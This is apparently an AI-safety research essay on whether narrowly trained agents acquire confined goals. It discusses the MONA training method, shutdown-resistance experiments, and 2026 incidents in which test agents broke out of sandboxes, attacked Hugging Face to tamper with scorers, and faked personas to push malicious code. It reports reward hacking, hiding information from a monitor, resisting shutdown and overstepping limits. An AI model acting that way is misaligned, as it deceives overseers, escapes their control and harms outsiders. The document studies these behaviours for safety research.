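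One of their arguments is that broad goals can be simpler than narrow ones, and training tends to favour simple solutions. "Follow instructions" is a shorter description than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time step". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from people's feedback to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. Similarly, "win games" might be easier to learn than "win games on this computer before six o'clock". They also point to people, who grow up seeking the approval of those around them and may end up seeking it from millions of strangers.

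Another argument is that training may remove narrow unwanted goals more effectively than broad ones. Suppose two systems each have an unwanted goal. One cares only about the current step, so it pursues its goal at once, gets a low reward, and has its goal changed by training. The other cares about the distant future. If it knows that training will change its goal if it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well until training is over, and the high reward it earns leaves its goal intact. A system can do this only if it understands a good deal about its own training, so withholding that knowledge would help prevent it.

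The post *Chess bots do not have goals* defends the opposite view. A chess engine gets no reward for winning once training ends. It doesn't object when an opponent makes an illegal move, try to frustrate human opponents, or look for more games to win. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are legal moves, but few would still look that way in the wider world. The post argues that training cannot pick out those few, and that any part of the network devoted to the wider world would not help it play chess.

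An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees in a reply that chess engines are safe, but for a different reason. The employee argues that the engines do pursue goals, but have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all and check that none is dangerous. A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, plus a choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far side. A model that writes text from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 different outputs that are just ten tokens long. The post's writer answers that the narrowness of training matters more than the number of outputs, and that a language model trained to play chess would get better at chess without developing any desire to win.

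Part of this dispute is about the word "goal". The writer means a simple description that predicts what a system does everywhere, and a chess engine clearly has no goal in that sense. But the argument from many utility functions doesn't show that training produces a confined goal. It leaves the system's behaviour outside the game undetermined, just as the training reward did for the agent with the network connection. The chess engine is harmless because it receives no inputs from outside the game and can't act there.

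Narrow training also seems less likely to have narrow effects in systems that start out as language models. A model that has already read about the wider world doesn't have to learn about it during chess training. Jose and Stastny's model practised on 103 programming problems and then behaved worse in an office scenario, probably because it had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. This means developers can't assume the effects of narrow training will stay narrow, though it isn't evidence of a desire to win. A prover trained from scratch on formal mathematics would have no such associations. The MIRI employee guesses that most theorem provers are basically safe, but adds that much depends on how people build them.

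### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Since a designer can't be sure what goal training will produce, it makes sense at least to avoid rewarding a system for influencing its operators. *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to do this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it reinforces a sequence in which one step sets up a larger reward later. At step *t*, it trains the agent to maximise

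*r*(*t*) + *γr*(*t* + 1) + *γ*²*r*(*t* + 2) + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a discount on later ones. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

*r*(*t*) + *A*(*t*)

Here *A*(*t*) is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

If a theorem prover gets a longer run by writing a misleading progress report, ordinary training credits the report with some of the reward for the finished proof. With MONA, the report's reward depends only on how the overseer rates it when the prover writes it.

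Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model:

- **Writing tests, then code.** The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
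- **Reviewing loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.
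- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent got 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and pushed both in. If an honest solution took 10 steps and the trick took 30, the trick would score 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, against 0.90 for honesty. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box.

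In the box-pushing environment, the experimenters also made the overseer's judgements less accurate. The agent then had to plan over more steps to do the task well, but even with a lot of error, the experimenters could find a planning horizon that gave good results without the trick.

The overseer must not base approval on what happens afterwards. In one version of the loan task, the experimenters tried to improve the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and rewarding the summary according to the result. The model soon learned to put the nationality into the tone of its summaries again, because the copy responded to it. The overseer therefore has to predict whether an action will help, which takes more skill than waiting to see if it did. A team could use a prediction market or commission research to make better predictions, but it would also have to check what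 the forecasters are predicting, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly forecast a high score without mentioning how the model would get it.

MONA also limits an agent's ability. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a mistake until they saw how well it worked. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. For a theorem prover this may be a serious loss, because a hard problem sometimes needs an unfamiliar line of attack. A proof checker can reliably verify a finished proof, so a designer might want to keep the reward for a correct proof and use approval only for messages and other actions that affect people.

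The method does not prevent cheating within a single step. The model in the programming task could still write a program that returned the expected answer to each test, and a prover could write a false report that its overseer likes. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge and too small to contain a dangerous action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this requirement to be a severe restriction for very capable systems. In early 2025, they advised developers of existing systems to improve their monitoring before using MONA, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

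MONA also can't remove a goal the model already had. It stops reinforcement learning from rewarding a plan to influence the operators, but a model might still follow such a plan because of the character it acquired earlier in training. Developers can accidentally bring back the incentive to influence the operators. If they train several models with MONA and release the one with the highest total reward, they select for long-term results, as Krueger and colleagues' population-based training does. It would be safer to choose between the models using the overseer's approval, or a separate test that the models could not influence.

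## Testing agents that were given tasks inside a sandbox

Since training doesn't settle what an agent will do with an option it never had, somebody has to give it such options and watch. Several organisations have set language models a task inside a sandbox and then found them interfering with an off-switch or with strangers' computers. This behaviour could have at least three causes:

- Training has taught the agent to value something beyond the task, such as staying switched on.
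- The agent cares only about the task, but something that affects the task lies outside the sandbox.
- The agent has misunderstood what its operators want or allow.

If an agent values staying switched on, its goal isn't confined, so its training has failed. But an agent that cares only about its task may have exactly the goal its designer chose, like Omohundro's chess robot. If the agent misunderstood its instructions, a better prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

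A tester can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the shutdown comes only after the agent has handed in its work, an agent that wants to stay on should still resist, but one that cares only about the task has no reason to. If the instructions make clear that shutdown takes priority over the task, resistance caused by a misunderstanding should disappear. Clear instructions are a poorer test of whether an agent resists in order to finish its task, because an agent trained to follow instructions may treat a new instruction as part of the task.

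### Mathematics problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade Research, which ran the chess study, reported the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. Thorstad describes a fuller version from 2026, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

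The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

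Thorstad urges caution about drawing broad conclusions from this because it was one study of one task, nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and the problem lay largely with Grok 4. But his point about Grok 4 holds only for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, all three models resisted about nine times in ten. Those runs are the closest to a confined goal, under which operators' wishes don't matter in themselves.

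The shutdown script was on the computer where the models were working, so they could disable it without leaving the sandbox. The study therefore tests whether a model will protect its run, but not whether it will leave the sandbox to do so.

### What clearer instructions changed

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why the models resisted. The model had to keep fetching problems until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. The shutdown warning came with the third problem, so a model that complied could never submit anything. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

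| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a model as failing unless it immediately fetched the next problem. A model that looked around first and then complied would have failed their test but passed Palisade's.

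Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the version with the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The two clarified versions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, with no resistance in 500 runs of each.

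Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own environment and found it less effective than theirs. They conclude that models are too sensitive to wording in this setting for it to reveal a mild preference for survival, though it does provide evidence against a strong one.

They don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere. Even within this experiment, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so a company that ran such an agent a million times could still see about 3,000 failures.

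In the comments, one reader objected that the experiment had missed the point. The reader argued that a model that protects its run to finish its task is already following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might follow from it. Another commenter replied that this was only a "narrow" form of instrumental convergence, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its current task is different from one that has learned in training to preserve itself whenever it can. The first reader saw no real difference, since a model that thought harder would notice that the same reasoning applies to most tasks.

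The narrow form is still a concern for someone judging a confined goal, and it is the only form the chess robot had. The last row of the table also fits the earlier account of stakes, since the model allows the shutdown once its answers are in and a shutdown can no longer affect them. So the reinterpretation weakens the case that these models wanted to survive, but it supports the claim that a modest task can give an agent a reason to resist its operators.

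### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must find and use a flaw in a given piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some agents reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

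METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission over one week and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

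Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. After reading about the benchmark online, they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of further intrusion did not raise their scores. In a causal influence diagram, this check would be an arrow from how the agents found the answer to their score. That arrow existed only in the agents' beliefs, so a designer who had drawn the true diagram would not have predicted the further intrusion.

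Pursuit of the task explains a good deal of this. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Misunderstanding explains much less, because although the agents were wrong about the scorer, some of them wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and carried on.

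Some of the agents' behavior also suggests wider interests. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test's infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced them. This model may have learned to look for a way round any difficult test. We can't tell from the records to what extent it had, because doing so was also the easiest way to complete this one.

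The agents didn't all behave alike. Some read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to this kind of test. Its staff had noticed unapproved internet access in late May, but those leading the response to an early July outage hadn't understood what it meant. The company is now also training models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop. In a later evaluation, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and software. This reduction came from protections around the task, and it is much larger than anyone should expect from a confined task alone.

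### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in the same month. In a total of 122 runs, it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

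In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of finding the problem and has found no evidence of resulting harm. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

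AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

Misunderstanding is therefore a more serious possibility than in the OpenAI case. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the permitted scope. But Mythos 5 behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

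Misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for four other incidents that Anthropic examined. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent that believes its testers will assume that real companies are part of the exercise.

### Telling the model that the target was real

AISI could test the misunderstanding explanation directly because it had the full record of the worst run. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. In long runs, a model relies on summaries it has written of its own earlier work. The researchers edited the summary from that point, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test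 and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the outside world.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 added statements, just as it did with none. But when the researchers asked it about the attack separately, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It could evidently draw the right conclusion from the facts, but this did not change what it did.

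Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs when the summary gave it the facts without telling it not to attack, but in only 3 of 25 when the summary also included that instruction. Three runs is still worrying, given the explicit prohibition. The difference suggests that the model wasn't simply mistaken about who the maintainer was, because the facts should have corrected that mistake and stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was doing something like motivated reasoning, probably because its training favoured finishing tasks. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

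The replays began after the model had prepared its attack, so they tested only whether it would stop. To test whether a model would start an attack, the researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had failed at a cybersecurity task and had to decide what to try next. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or less.

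Some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might go further if the obstacles were smaller. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried either, but Anthropic's newer models also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is less alarming than it looks, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it may have thought that nobody could get hurt.

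### Why these results don't test the proposal

In the OpenAI and AISI tests, agents given a task inside a sandbox acted outside it, mostly to help complete the task. This is good evidence against the idea that a bounded task keeps an agent's attention within its bounds. It also makes it hard to dismiss the counterargument to confined goals as a purely philosophical concern about chess robots.

But nobody had trained any of these models to have a confined goal. They were general-purpose language models that received a task in a prompt, in addition to whatever they had learned from ordinary text and many training environments. Nobody knows what Mythos 5's objective is, or whether it has a single objective.

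A real confined goal could make an agent behave worse. The agents that refused to attack Hugging Face gave ethical reasons, and the order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most runs. An agent with a confined goal would have no ethical objections, and it would have no reason to obey the order unless disobedience lowered its score. But if the same agents had had a causally local goal, they would have gained nothing from Hugging Face's data.

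### A direct test

An experimenter who wants to test the proposal has to train agents towards these goals and then give them options on which the goals disagree. The 100 simulated puzzles from earlier would do, with the same 20% risk of a halt after puzzle 50. In each test run, the agent can simply work or take one further option:

- Send a false report that cuts the risk of a halt to 5% and takes three puzzles' worth of time.
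- Send a false report with the same effect that takes 12 puzzles' worth of time.
- Stop keeping its activity log, which frees time for five bonus puzzles early in the run but makes the operators certain to halt it after puzzle 50.

The table gives the expected score under each goal. The last column gives the chance of a full run for an agent that has learned to value staying on.

| What the agent does | Confined goal | Causally local goal | Staying on |
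|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 90 | 90 | 80% |
| Sends the cheap false report | 94.5 | 87 | 95% |
| Sends the expensive false report | 85.5 | 78 | 95% |
| Stops keeping its log | 55 | 95 | 0% |

An agent with a confined goal should send the cheap report and refuse the other two options. An agent with a causally local goal should send neither report but drop its log. An agent that wants to stay on should send either report, whatever sending it requires. The expensive report is the most useful option because it distinguishes an agent that resists a halt for the sake of the puzzles from one that resists because it wants to stay on.

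The experimenter would need at least three groups of agents, all starting from the same model:

1. The first group earns reward for the number of puzzles it actually solves.
2. The second earns reward for the number it would have solved if its reports and logs had left the risk of a halt at 20%. A training program can calculate this by running each simulated episode again with the operators' choice fixed.
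3. The third gets no special training, only a prompt telling it to care about nothing except the puzzles. This is roughly what existing tests examine.

Each trained group should contain several agents from separate training runs, since one run may produce an unusual goal by chance. Training has to include some options like the false report, or the first two groups would earn the same rewards. The final test should use unfamiliar options, such as an imitation of a neighbour's computer or a second operator whom the agent has never dealt with. The experiment is also worth repeating with small agents trained from scratch on puzzles, because a language model already has associations about lying and obedience.

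Several controls would guard against the confusions in the earlier studies:

- In some runs, the operators follow a fixed timetable and the agent knows it. A false report is then useless for the puzzles, so an agent that still sends one is acting from habit or error.
- In others, the only halt comes after the last puzzle has been scored. This is Rajamanoharan and Nanda's control, and an agent that cares only about the puzzles has no reason to resist.
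- Half of all the runs include a clear statement that false reports are forbidden and that a halt takes priority. If this changes what an agent does, its goal depends on more than the puzzles, or it had misunderstood the rules.
- Before the test, the experimenter asks each agent how likely a halt is with and without a report. An agent that doesn't know that reports work can't reveal whether it would use them.
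- In a separate set of runs, the experimenter rewards false reports directly, to check that the agents are able to write convincing ones. Without this check, a failure like GPT-5.5's could pass for restraint.

Everything outside the puzzles must be simulated on machines that cannot reach real people. An experimenter also needs about 3,000 runs without interference to rule out an interference rate above one in a thousand.

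If the first group sends the cheap report and refuses the expensive one, its training has worked but has still produced agents that deceive their operators, which would be the clearest confirmation of the counterargument. If the second group sends neither report and drops its log, the causal limit works but still has its known weakness. The result would be hard to interpret if the first group never interfered, even though its members knew that reports work and could write them. They might have learned restraint that nobody rewarded, or they might have recognised the test, and the experimenter would need transparency tools to find out which.
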